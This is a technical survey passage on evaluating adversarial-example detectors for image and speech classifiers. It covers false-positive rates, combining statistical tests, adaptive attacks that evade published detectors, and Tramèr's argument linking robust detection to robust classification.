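Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Simes sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and takes the smallest of 3p₁, 3p₂/2 and 3p₃/3, so several moderately low p-values can together lower the result. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) uses Simes to combine the channels of a network layer and notes that its result is never larger than Bonferroni's. Simes therefore flags at least as many attacks.

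Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so it works well when every p-value is slightly low, as for input A. But it assumes the tests are independent, and tests on the same image rarely are. If three tests always gave the same p-value, a Fisher test set to a 5% false-positive rate would flag 12.3% of clean inputs. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) names the independence assumption as a weakness and offers the harmonic mean of the p-values as an alternative.

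*p-DkNN* (2022) is a detector that compares an input's internal features with those of stored examples. It averages p-values across layers because neighbouring layers are expected to be strongly related. Doubling the average gives a valid p-value however the layers depend on each other, but many ordinary layers can mask one very suspicious layer, as happens with input B.

Adding up raw scores can also fail, as in Magesh and colleagues' example of an attack that raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, leaving the sum unchanged. Suppose two independent scores follow a standard normal curve on clean inputs, and the attack moves them by +3 and −3. A test of the sum at a 5% FPR catches 5% of these attacks, while two separate tests at 2.5% each catch about 85%. If the attack instead raises both scores by 1, the sum test catches about 41% and the separate tests about 31%.

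An operator with enough clean data can avoid most of these assumptions by calibrating the combined score on clean inputs as a single score. Feature squeezing does this with the maximum over its squeezers, and Yun and colleagues do it with their combined score, so extra checks raise the threshold instead of the expected FPR. Bonferroni is safer when the operator can't spare clean inputs for this step, but its threshold for each test becomes very strict when there are many tests. For 512 channels and a 5% target, a single channel must reach a p-value below 0.0001, which requires at least 10,239 calibration inputs.

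### Clean inputs that differ from the calibration set

More calibration data doesn't help if it comes from a different source than the inputs the detector receives in use. The clearest measurements come from *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, where the detector based on 24 output shifts failed under JPEG compression. That detector was trained on adversarial examples, so it is supervised, but it relies on the same kind of instability as many unsupervised detectors.

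In the pilot test, the detector flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked AI-generated images. The researchers then ran it on a competition's test images and estimated each image's JPEG quality from the visible block pattern.

| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
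| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

The FPR over all 6,002 images is about 27%. Compression probably isn't the only cause, since even the best-quality group had a rate many times the pilot's, and the pilot measured its rate on generated images rather than real ones. In a small control experiment with 20 real photographs, JPEG compression produced shifts more like an attack's than blur or random noise did.

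Noise has affected other detectors less, at least in the tests their developers chose. VisionGuard, described in *Real-Time Detectors for Digital and Physical Adversarial Inputs to Perception Systems* (2020), compares the classifier's outputs before and after a transformation such as JPEG compression. Its scores did not separate clean images from copies with random noise, so its developers expect no extra false alarms from sources such as dust on a lens.

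Kaul and colleagues report 96.4% accuracy for their prime-rounding detector in a test with Gaussian noise. If half of the test inputs were adversarial, their figures imply an FPR of about 3%. The noisy images came from a benchmark that also includes blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, but they report results only for the noise. Elsewhere they treat Gaussian blur as an attack, so flagging a blurred photograph could count as a correct detection in one test and a false positive in another.

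Strong noise can still raise the FPR a lot. It took Yun and colleagues' detector from a target of 5% to 17.5%.

Recalibrating on images from the new source can restore the average false-positive rate, as Yun and colleagues found, but the rate may still differ widely between groups. In the JPEG test, images with an estimated quality below 60 made up a fifth of the total but 58% of the false alarms. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the total number of false alarms, but people with old phones or slow connections would still have far more of their pictures rejected than others. An operator who can estimate image quality could set a threshold for each quality level, though each level would need its own few hundred calibration images.

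### A million inputs and a hundred attacks

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Among a million inputs there are 100 attacks, and the detector flags 85 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which is 49,995 false alarms. About one flagged input in 589 is an attack. Reviewing the false alarms at one minute each would take about 833 hours.

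Stefan Axelsson made this argument around 2000 about intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in records of computer activity. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, T the detection rate and F the FPR, the share of flags that are real attacks is

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

When attacks are rare, 1 − π is close to 1 and πT is tiny, so precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate F. Doubling the detection rate T can at most double the precision, while cutting F to a hundredth can raise it almost a hundredfold. The table shows results for a million inputs under different assumptions. Its third row uses feature squeezing's results at the stricter CIFAR-10 threshold.

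| Attacks | Detection rate | FPR | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 85% | 5% | 8,500 | 49,500 | 14.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 5% | 85 | 49,995 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61.88% | 1.28% | 62 | 12,799 | 0.48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 0.0085% | 85 | 85 | 50% |

For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the FPR has to fall to about 0.0085%, roughly 1/600 of the usual 5%, with no drop in the detection rate. Even lowering the FPR from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 by 23 percentage points.

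It would also take far more clean data than most of these papers used. Yun and colleagues' rule needs at least 11,764 calibration images to set such a threshold, and with that minimum the threshold is the highest clean score. A tester would have to run about 35,000 new clean images without a false alarm to confirm the rate with 95% confidence. Tests with 500 clean images per dataset can't show whether a detector comes close to this rate.

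Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false, instead of the FPR. Given the p-values of m inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q / m, where q is the tolerated share of false flags. It then flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the procedure controls the false discovery rate for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on one calibration set. This dependence invalidates Fisher's test, which checks whether a group of inputs contains any outliers.

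However, the procedure doesn't make the problem easier. With a million inputs and q = 50%, it can flag 170 inputs only if all their p-values are at most 170 × 0.5 / 1,000,000, which is again 0.0085%. If few attacks have p-values that low, the procedure flags almost nothing.

False alarms matter less when responding to a flag takes little work. A system could send flagged inputs to a slower detector instead of a person. If that detector also caught 85% of attacks at a 5% FPR, and the two detectors' errors were unrelated, about 72 attacks and 2,500 false alarms would remain, or about 35 false alarms per attack. The errors are probably related, though, since a badly compressed photograph may trigger both detectors.

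### Testing a batch of inputs instead

Weak evidence about single inputs can add up over a group. At a 5% FPR, an account that sends 100 clean images should get about 5 flags, while one that sends 100 attacks should get about 85. The batch test in *USAD* also pools evidence, but it compares a group of queries with a clean reference set instead of flagging single inputs.

One of its two measurements is the spread of the classifier's internal features. For a set Z of images,

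V(Z) = 1 − average similarity between different images in Z

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. The test statistic is the squared difference between V for the batch and V for the reference set. If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference set and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the statistic is 0.09. The other measurement, of how the features respond to random noise, covers both how much they vary and in which directions. The test then combines the two measurements, giving less weight to information that they share.

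The test then compares the result with those from R random splits of the pooled images:

p = (1 + number of random splits with at least as large a difference) / (R + 1)

With 99 splits and a 5% target, the test flags the batch if at most four splits produce a difference as large as the real one. *USAD* proves that, with this target, the probability of flagging a clean batch is at most 5% for any number of splits. In one experiment, the test flagged 3.8% of clean batches of 50.

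This proof assumes that the clean batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set, so it doesn't cover harmless changes in the data. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, the spread measurement alone flagged 9.75% of batches and the noise measurement 7.77%, against a 5% target. When the thresholds were raised until each measurement flagged only 1% of these batches, more than 99.5% of PGD batches were still detected, but setting thresholds this way requires examples of the harmless change in advance.

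The 5% also applies to each batch separately, so a service that tests 1,000 clean batches a day should expect up to 50 false alarms. The guarantee doesn't extend to individual inputs. The test can rank the images in a flagged batch by how much they contributed to the result, but it doesn't control the error rate of that ranking.

Rare attacks remain a problem when they are scattered among clean inputs. *USAD* measured how often the test flagged CIFAR-10 batches in which only some images were PGD examples. The attack budget was 8/255, and the reference set had 100 images.

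| Share of attacks in the batch | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

If the million inputs in the earlier example, which include 100 attacks, are divided into 20,000 batches of 50, about 100 batches contain one attack each. Attacks make up 2% of the inputs in those batches. The test flags 5% of such batches, which is also the most it may flag among clean ones. It would find about five of the attacked batches and could raise around 995 false alarms on the rest, so a flagged batch would be no more likely than any other to contain an attack.

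The size of the reference set limits how much larger batches help. With n reference images and m queries, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m). If n is 100, increasing m from 50 to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only from 33 to 91, and it can never exceed 100. If the share of attacks halves, keeping the same detection rate requires about four times the effective sample size.

The test is better suited to attacks that arrive together. An operator could group queries by account instead of by time, so that other users' inputs don't dilute an attacker's. If five of an account's 50 images were attacks of the kind in the table, the test would flag the account about 65% of the time. But one person's clean photographs often share a camera and a subject, so they may differ from the reference set and cause false alarms that the 5% guarantee doesn't cover.

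## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits of detection

The static tests measured how many of an existing attack's examples a detector flags. An attacker who knows the detector can discard every example it would flag, and needs only one that stays within the perturbation budget and fools both the classifier and the detector.

The false-positive rate (FPR) determines how ordinary an adversarial example has to look to evade the detector. At an FPR of 5%, it only needs a lower anomaly score than the most unusual 5% of clean inputs, but at 50% it needs a lower score than the median clean input.

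A detector that withstands an attack may still be vulnerable, because the attack may have been weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, write that only a handful of the hundreds of proposed defences have proved as robust as claimed, because weak attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. A detection rate measured against an attacker who knows the detector is therefore at best an upper bound on the rate against the strongest possible attack.

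### The dispute over feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017; not the BEYOND team), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an early version of feature squeezing that used colour reduction and a median filter. They used up to 100 images per dataset and fooled both the classifier and the detector on every one. The detector's threshold on MNIST was 0.3076, the best setting in the early experiments. CIFAR-10 had no recommended threshold, but the adversarial examples scored 0.168 on average, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals. A threshold low enough to catch most of them would probably have flagged a large share of clean images too. The paper gives no FPR for either dataset.

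The attack needed larger changes than an attack on the classifier alone. The average L2 distance rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. He and colleagues call these changes small, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that people start to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distance of about 3.8. The changes were therefore probably visible on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

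Even these distances may be larger than an attacker needs. On CIFAR-10, the examples that beat colour reduction alone were an average distance of 0.95 from the original images, compared with 0.60 for those that beat the full detector. The full detector should be at least as hard to beat, because an example that beats it normally also has to fool the classifier after colour reduction. The attack on colour reduction alone must therefore have missed closer examples.

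Xu and colleagues responded by running the attack on their 2018 MNIST detector. Its threshold was 0.0029, about a hundredth of the earlier one, and its false-positive rate was 3.98%. They also used a different classifier. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 100 images.

| Squeezers and attacker | Any wrong label | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed squeezers, unlimited changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
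| Fixed squeezers, changes capped at 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random squeezer, attacker ignores the randomness | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random squeezer, attacker allows for the randomness | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Xu and colleagues consider the first row a poor measure of robustness, because an attacker who can change pixels without limit can always force an error by making the picture unrecognisable. In the successful examples, the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.79 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Papers on MNIST often allow a maximum change of 0.3, and the attack almost never worked under that limit.

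The capped test was weak, however, because the attack searched for examples with a small L2 distance and the researchers clipped the changes to 0.3 only afterward. An attack that searched within the cap from the start might have found more examples.

Part of the result is probably real, though, because one-bit rounding undoes changes of up to 0.3 to most MNIST pixels. The attacker therefore has little influence on the rounded copy, but to evade detection must make the prediction for the altered image match the prediction for that copy almost exactly. Colour photographs lack this protection. Xu and colleagues did not test informed attackers on their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet detectors, because they lacked a suitable implementation of non-local means.

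### Does randomness help?

An informed attacker has to know what the squeezers will do, so Xu and colleagues tried making them unpredictable. The one-bit filter had always rounded at 0.5. They had it draw its cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, and the attacker's success rate at producing any wrong label fell from 68% to 17%.

The attacker's success rate rose again to 46.5% once the attacker prepared for a range of cutoffs. When aiming for the least likely class, the prepared attacker succeeded 28.5% of the time, no worse than the 24% against fixed squeezers, given the small sample. Randomness did force the attacker to make larger changes. When any wrong label would do, the average L2 distance rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and many of the pictures looked suspicious or unrecognisable. None of these tests capped the size of the changes, so they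 don't show what randomness adds when the changes have to be small.

A randomised detector also gives an attacker a reason to try again. If an image had a 17% chance of getting through on each attempt, it would get through at least once in five attempts about 61% of the time. But each failure could raise a flag, so this matters most when the operator doesn't connect repeated attempts by the same user. The paper gives no FPR for the randomised detector, although a varying cutoff also changes the scores of clean images.

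### Ten detectors and MagNet

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some were trained on adversarial examples and others only on clean data. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against a static attacker. Attackers who knew the detector evaded all ten. Five did not make attacks any harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

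One of the ten detectors was a second network trained on the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner (CW) examples, at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 28%. An attacker who knew the detector evaded it by increasing the average L2 distance between the original and altered images from 0.17 to 0.23, which was still too small a change to see.

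Another detector, which needs only clean data, estimates how close an input's features in the last hidden layer are to those of clean images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it rated 80% of static CW examples as more typical than the photographs they came from. It worked better on MNIST, where the informed attack had to move images an average distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05. But Carlini and Wagner required each of these examples to score as more typical than half of the training images, so the examples would have escaped detection even at an FPR of about 50%.

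Results on MNIST were misleading in another case too. A detector based on principal component analysis, which represents images as sums of common patterns, found a clear difference between clean and adversarial digits. This was because MNIST images have black borders, which attacks tend to make slightly grey. The detector found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

The study also shows that a weak informed attack can easily make a detector look more robust than it is. One detector runs the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and flags inputs whose predictions vary. The first informed attack left 60% of examples detected because it combined the attacker's two goals poorly, which gave the search little guidance. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack and evaded this detector as well.

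Meng and Chen reported that MagNet handled more than 99% of static CW examples on MNIST at every confidence setting they tried. They did not claim that it would withstand an attacker who knew everything about it, but they expected it to hold if the attacker knew the design and not the trained autoencoders, some of which MagNet picks at random. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this case in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, using 1,000 images per dataset. Their targeted attacks succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

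In that test, MagNet's threshold rejected only 0.1% of clean images, which made evasion easier than a 5% FPR would have. A stricter threshold might have forced larger changes, but the paper doesn't test one. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that MagNet also fails against static attacks that limit the sum of all changes.

Combining detectors did not solve the problem either. Warren He and colleagues used three of the ten detectors together on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them did. The L2 distance the attacker needed rose from 0.11 to 0.18, but the changes to the image were still too small to see. Examples made to fool one of the three also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. The difficulty of an attack therefore grows more slowly than the number of detectors, while each extra detector can add false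 positives.

### Four detectors at false-positive rates of 5% and 50%

Later papers often included tests with attacks that took the detector into account, but many of those attacks wasted their perturbation budget, for example by making an image look extremely ordinary to the detector while the classifier still labelled it correctly. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduced two attacks that avoid this and tested them on four detectors that nobody had yet broken.

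The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded. Where both attacks ran, it gives the result of the better one. The budgets are L-infinity limits on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.031 is about 8/255. The second column gives the highest success rate that Bryniarski and colleagues list from each detector's original paper.

| Detector | Original paper | Budget 0.01, FPR 5% | Budget 0.01, FPR 50% | Budget 0.031, FPR 5% | Budget 0.031, FPR 50% |
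|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| SID | 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the larger budget, all four detectors stopped fewer than half of the attacks, even though they also rejected half of all clean images. Flagging half of all inputs at random would have stopped more attacks, so raising the FPR could not make these detectors effective.

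Unlike the unsupervised detectors, DLA and SPAM train on adversarial examples, and Trapdoor plants patterns in the classifier to lure attackers. The SPAM test also used a simplified reimplementation. But other researchers have since run the same attacks on feature squeezing and MagNet, with similar results.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

Shen and colleagues ran these tests in 2026 to compare Falcon with five other detectors. The ranges cover both attacks. For every detector except CNet, MIAED and Falcon, they also cover two settings, one in which the detector's training images include all of the classifier's labels and one in which they include only some.

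| Detector | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 5% | 0.08–0.14% |
| MagNet | 5% | 1.1–1.4% |
| MIAED | 5% | 9.9–10.1% |
| CNet | 5% | 47.9–48.7% |
| RS | 10–11% | 57.5–58.1% |
| Falcon, all labels | 5% | 64.0–64.4% |

Feature squeezing flagged about one adversarial example in 700 at a threshold where it flagged one clean image in 20. It scored the adversarial examples as far more normal than clean images.

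In all tests against attackers who knew the detector, Falcon caught at least 51.7% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The lowest rates came from ImageNet when Falcon had not seen all the labels. When it had seen them all, the lowest rate was 60.5%, although the paper's text reports more than 64%. Against static attackers, Falcon caught at least 81% in both settings.

The tests have weaknesses. In one strategy, the attacker could change only the regions that matter most for the label. This restriction handicaps the attacker, so Falcon's high detection rates there (80% to 99%) are weak evidence of robustness. The PGD attacks ran for only 40 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 against MagNet. More steps don't guarantee a stronger attack, but 40 is few for a search that must meet two conditions.

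The attacks on Falcon probably missed stronger adversarial examples, and the clearest warning sign is how little a larger budget helped. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 75/255, Falcon's AUC fell only from 0.914 to 0.875 under one strategy and from 0.922 to 0.880 under another. Shen and colleagues present this as robustness. But a strong attack should do much better with the larger budget, which allows every example the smaller one does and vastly more, since the attacker can shift every pixel by almost a third of the brightness range.

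Yun and colleagues tested their 2025 detector, which reconstructs earlier layers from the last one, against one of the same attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They report robust accuracy, here the share of attacks that fail because the detector flags the image or the classifier isn't fooled, so it can be higher than the detection rate.

| Detector | Budget 0.01, FPR 5% | Budget 0.01, FPR 50% | Budget 8/255, FPR 5% | Budget 8/255, FPR 50% |
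|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' detector | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |

About two-thirds of the adaptive attacks on the new detector and 86% of those on BEYOND succeeded at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Both detectors had mostly achieved AUCs above 0.95 against static attackers.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The paper lists a robust accuracy of 62.6% for DLA at the smaller budget, which matches the result of the weaker of the two 2021 attacks, while the stronger one had reduced it to 17%. If Yun and colleagues used only the attack that was weaker against DLA, the other might also be more effective against their own detector. They acknowledge that they have not tested attacks designed to break their main assumption, for example by disturbing several layers and the output at once.

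### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

No number of failed attacks can prove that a detector is robust. Tramèr proved that a robust detector would also provide a robust classifier, which gives another way to judge claims of robustness.

Take a system with a "reject" option that is robust on a clean image x at distance ε, so it gives x the correct label y and every image within ε either y or "reject". Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that always gives a label. For an input x′, the classifier works as follows:

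1. Run the system on x′. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

This classifier is robust on x at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. If the system accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search will find an accepted image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts x. The search may find a different image z instead, but then

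distance(x, z) ≤ distance(x, x′) + distance(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust at distance ε and accepted z, so it must have given z the label y. The classifier therefore returns the correct label in every case.

Suppose the clean image is at 0 on a number line and ε is 4, so every point the detector accepts between −4 and 4 has the right label. If an attacker moves the image to 2, the classifier searches within 2 of that point, from 0 to 4. Every accepted point in that range is correct, and 0 is one of them. If the attacker could move the image to 3, the search would run from 1 to 5 and might find an accepted point between 4 and 5 with a wrong label. The guarantee therefore covers only attacks of up to ε/2.

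The proof is similar to a result about error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof works for any true measure of distance, including the L2 and L-infinity norms, but it doesn't cover adversarial patches because their usual measure of size doesn't satisfy the inequality above.

### Where the false-positive rate enters

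The search is certain to succeed only because the system accepts the clean image x. If the system flags x, the search may find nothing, or only images with wrong labels. Each false positive can therefore become an error of the new classifier. So can each attack that the detector misses, and each clean image that the original classifier gets wrong. In the worst case, these errors never overlap, which gives

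robust accuracy at ε/2 ≥ 1 − FPR − share of attacks missed − ordinary error rate

If a detector has an FPR of 5% and misses 10% of the strongest attacks, and its classifier is wrong on 5% of clean images, the combination would imply a robust accuracy of at least 80% at half the budget. With an FPR of 50%, the guarantee would fall to 35%. A detector that seems to stop most attacks can therefore imply little about classification if it also rejects many clean inputs.

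The new classifier would usually be too slow to use. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it has to search within 4/255 of the input, where each pixel value can take up to nine levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the classifier may have to check up to 9^3072 images. It needs only one that the detector accepts, so a faster search might often succeed, but nobody can guarantee that it will when the detector is a deep network.

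Tramèr also proves the reverse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has an image with a different label within ε/2 of it. If it accepted an altered image x′ with a wrong label, at most ε from the original x, then every image within ε/2 of x′ would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the robust classifier gives the right label, so the detector cannot accept x′.

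This detector would have many false positives. It accepts a clean image with the right label only if the classifier is robust on that image. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. A detector built from it would cover attacks up to 8/255, but it would flag or mislabel about 21% of clean images.

### What strong detection claims imply

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, comparing the robust accuracy each one implied at half its budget with that of the best known classifier. Twelve implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Most had faced only static attacks, whose results he treated as estimates of the worst case. These are the detectors already familiar from the earlier tests:

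| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues' combined tests | ImageNet, L-infinity 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

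Some of these figures look too high. NIC flagged about 4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the 96% figure seems to leave out the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Including an error rate of about 5% would lower it to roughly 91%, still above the best classifier's figure. The correction matters more for feature squeezing, whose ImageNet detector flagged 8.3% of clean images and missed 14.1% of attacks, and whose classifier was wrong on about 32% of clean images. With these rates, the formula guarantees only 46%, below the best classifier's 54%, so those results alone don't imply a breakthrough.

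Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because the main obstacle to robustness seems to be a shortage of data. This is the main point of dispute, since a defender could argue that unlimited computing time might make robustness easy. Researchers can already train CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist attacks on every training image, but the robustness doesn't fully carry over to new images. The constructed classifier uses no additional data and spends its extra time only when it labels an input. Tramèr acknowledges that this is evidence, not proof, so a strong detection claim could still be true. But such a claim deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have solved robust classification.

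Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255. Allowing a defence to reject inputs seems to do little more than double the perturbation size it can handle.

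The same check applies to the newer claims. On CIFAR-10, Falcon's lowest detection rate against informed attackers was 66.5% at 8/255, with an FPR of 5% and a classifier error rate of 5.25%. This implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at 4/255, well below the 79% that a classifier had already achieved. The claim is plausible because it doesn't imply a breakthrough, but the check doesn't confirm it. Yun and colleagues reported an even weaker result at 8/255.

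Falcon's AUC at 75/255 is 0.875. Any detector has some threshold at which the FPR and the share of missed attacks add up to at most √(2 × (1 − AUC)), which is 50% here. If Falcon's curve comes from CIFAR-10, it implies that a classifier exists that is right at least 45% of the time at 37.5/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison was right 44% of the time at 13/255, about a third of that distance. A weak attack is a much more likely explanation for Falcon's results than such a large gain in robustness.

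### When the true class changes but the prediction does not

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* tested its detector against attackers who knew about it. On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 8.9, the paper reported that the detector missed at most 5% of attacks at an FPR of up to 20%. Tramèr points out that this budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. A detector can't reliably flag genuine digits without a high FPR, so the test must have used a weak attack.

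The example also shows a gap in the usual definition of an adversarial example, which assumes that the correct label stays the same for every change within the attacker's budget. If an attacker adds strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, the correct label changes, and a classifier that still predicts "3" is wrong. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues studied such inputs, known as invariance-based adversarial examples. They exploit a classifier's insensitivity to meaningful changes, rather than the oversensitivity to irrelevant ones that ordinary adversarial examples exploit.

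Stability checks flag predictions that change too easily, so they are poorly suited to this error. Suppose the classifier responds to the altered digit and its squeezed copy exactly as it did to the original and its squeezed copy. The feature-squeezing score is then the same before and after the attack. The detector flags the altered digit only if it would have flagged the original, so its detection rate equals its FPR at every threshold. The same is true of checks that use noise, cropping or shuffling, whenever the classifier responds to the transformed copies as it did before the attack.

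Other detectors might do better, but only in some cases. A denoiser would probably accept the new 8, because it looks like an ordinary digit. A layer check could detect that the early layers respond as they do to an 8 and the later ones as they do to a 3, unless the early layers also ignore the added strokes. A second classifier could disagree with the first if it doesn't share its blind spot.

Tramèr, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2020 that making a classifier more robust in the usual sense can make this problem worse. Suppose a clean 3 and a clean 8 are 6 apart in L2 distance. A classifier that keeps its label for every change of up to 8.9 must give both digits the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Requiring robustness only to smaller changes reduces the risk, but a few well-placed strokes can change which digit an image shows while moving it only a modest distance.

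Ordinary tests of detectors can't reveal these failures, because an attack counts as successful only when the classifier's label changes. To measure these failures, people would have to look at each altered image and decide what it now shows.

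## The same checks for speech, text and vision-language models

The squeezing score compares two lists of class probabilities, but speech recognisers and chatbots return sentences, so a detector that alters their input needs another way to measure how much the output changed. Text is also harder to alter slightly, because words can't be rounded the way pixel values can.

### Speech: comparing two transcripts

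An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser hears a phrase of the attacker's choosing. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording twice, once as it is and once after altering it, and flag it if the transcripts differ too much. They measure the difference with a character error rate (CER):

CER = edit distance / length of the longer transcript

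The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one transcript into the other.

In one test, an attack made Google's Lingvo recogniser transcribe a recording as "hey google cancel my medical appointment". Quantising the recording, which rounds each sample of the sound wave, changed only the start of the transcript, from "hey google" to "hey de laggle". That is 6 edits, and the longer transcript has 43 characters, so the CER is 6/43, or 0.14. The threshold for this alteration was 0.26, so the check would miss the attack. Lowering the recording's sampling rate instead produced a transcript of 15 unrelated words, which puts the CER above that alteration's threshold of 0.48.

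Two other alterations rebuild the sound from a compressed description. A Mel spectrogram records how loud each band of pitches is over time, with the bands spaced to suit human hearing. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes speech with a simple model of the vocal tract. The table gives results for another recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech. The universal attack adds the same noise to every recording and is meant only to garble the transcript.

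| Alteration | Threshold | Accuracy, targeted attack | Accuracy, universal attack | AUC, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 0.48 | 100% | 88% | 0.31 |
| Quantising to 6 bits | 0.44 | 98.5% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Filtering out high and low pitches | 0.32 | 99.5% | 86% | 0.45 |
| Mel spectrogram | 0.33 | 100% | 92% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 0.38 | 100% | 83% | 0.94 |

Hussain and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated clean from adversarial recordings in a separate set, so the detector as tested is not fully unsupervised. They report accuracies rather than false-positive rates (FPRs) at these thresholds, but the table allows some FPRs to be calculated. With LPC, 100% accuracy against the targeted attack means no false alarms on 100 clean recordings. If the universal test used the same recordings, its 83% accuracy implies a detection rate of 66% at an FPR of 0%.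 Some of the misses may be harmless, because the universal attack failed on 19% of recordings. A sample of 100 clean recordings is also too small to rule out a true FPR of about 3%.

The last column shows attacks designed to produce the same phrase before and after the alteration. The first three alterations have AUCs below 0.5, so the adversarial recordings were usually more stable than clean ones. The Mel spectrogram and LPC had higher AUCs, although the attack often failed outright at this noise limit. At eight times the limit, their AUCs fell to 0.48 and 0.21, but people could clearly hear the noise.

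### Speech: comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, don't alter the sound at all. They cut the recording short, transcribe the first part, and compare the result with the beginning of the full transcript. An attack designed to work on the whole recording may fall apart when the recogniser hears only half of it. The distance is the word error rate (WER), which counts edits in whole words and divides by the number of words in the reference text. These are two of their examples:

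| Recording | Start of the full transcript | Transcript of the first half | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | then good bye said the rats | then good bye said the raps | 1/6 = 17% |
| Adversarial | this is an | thes on adequate | 3/3 = 100% |

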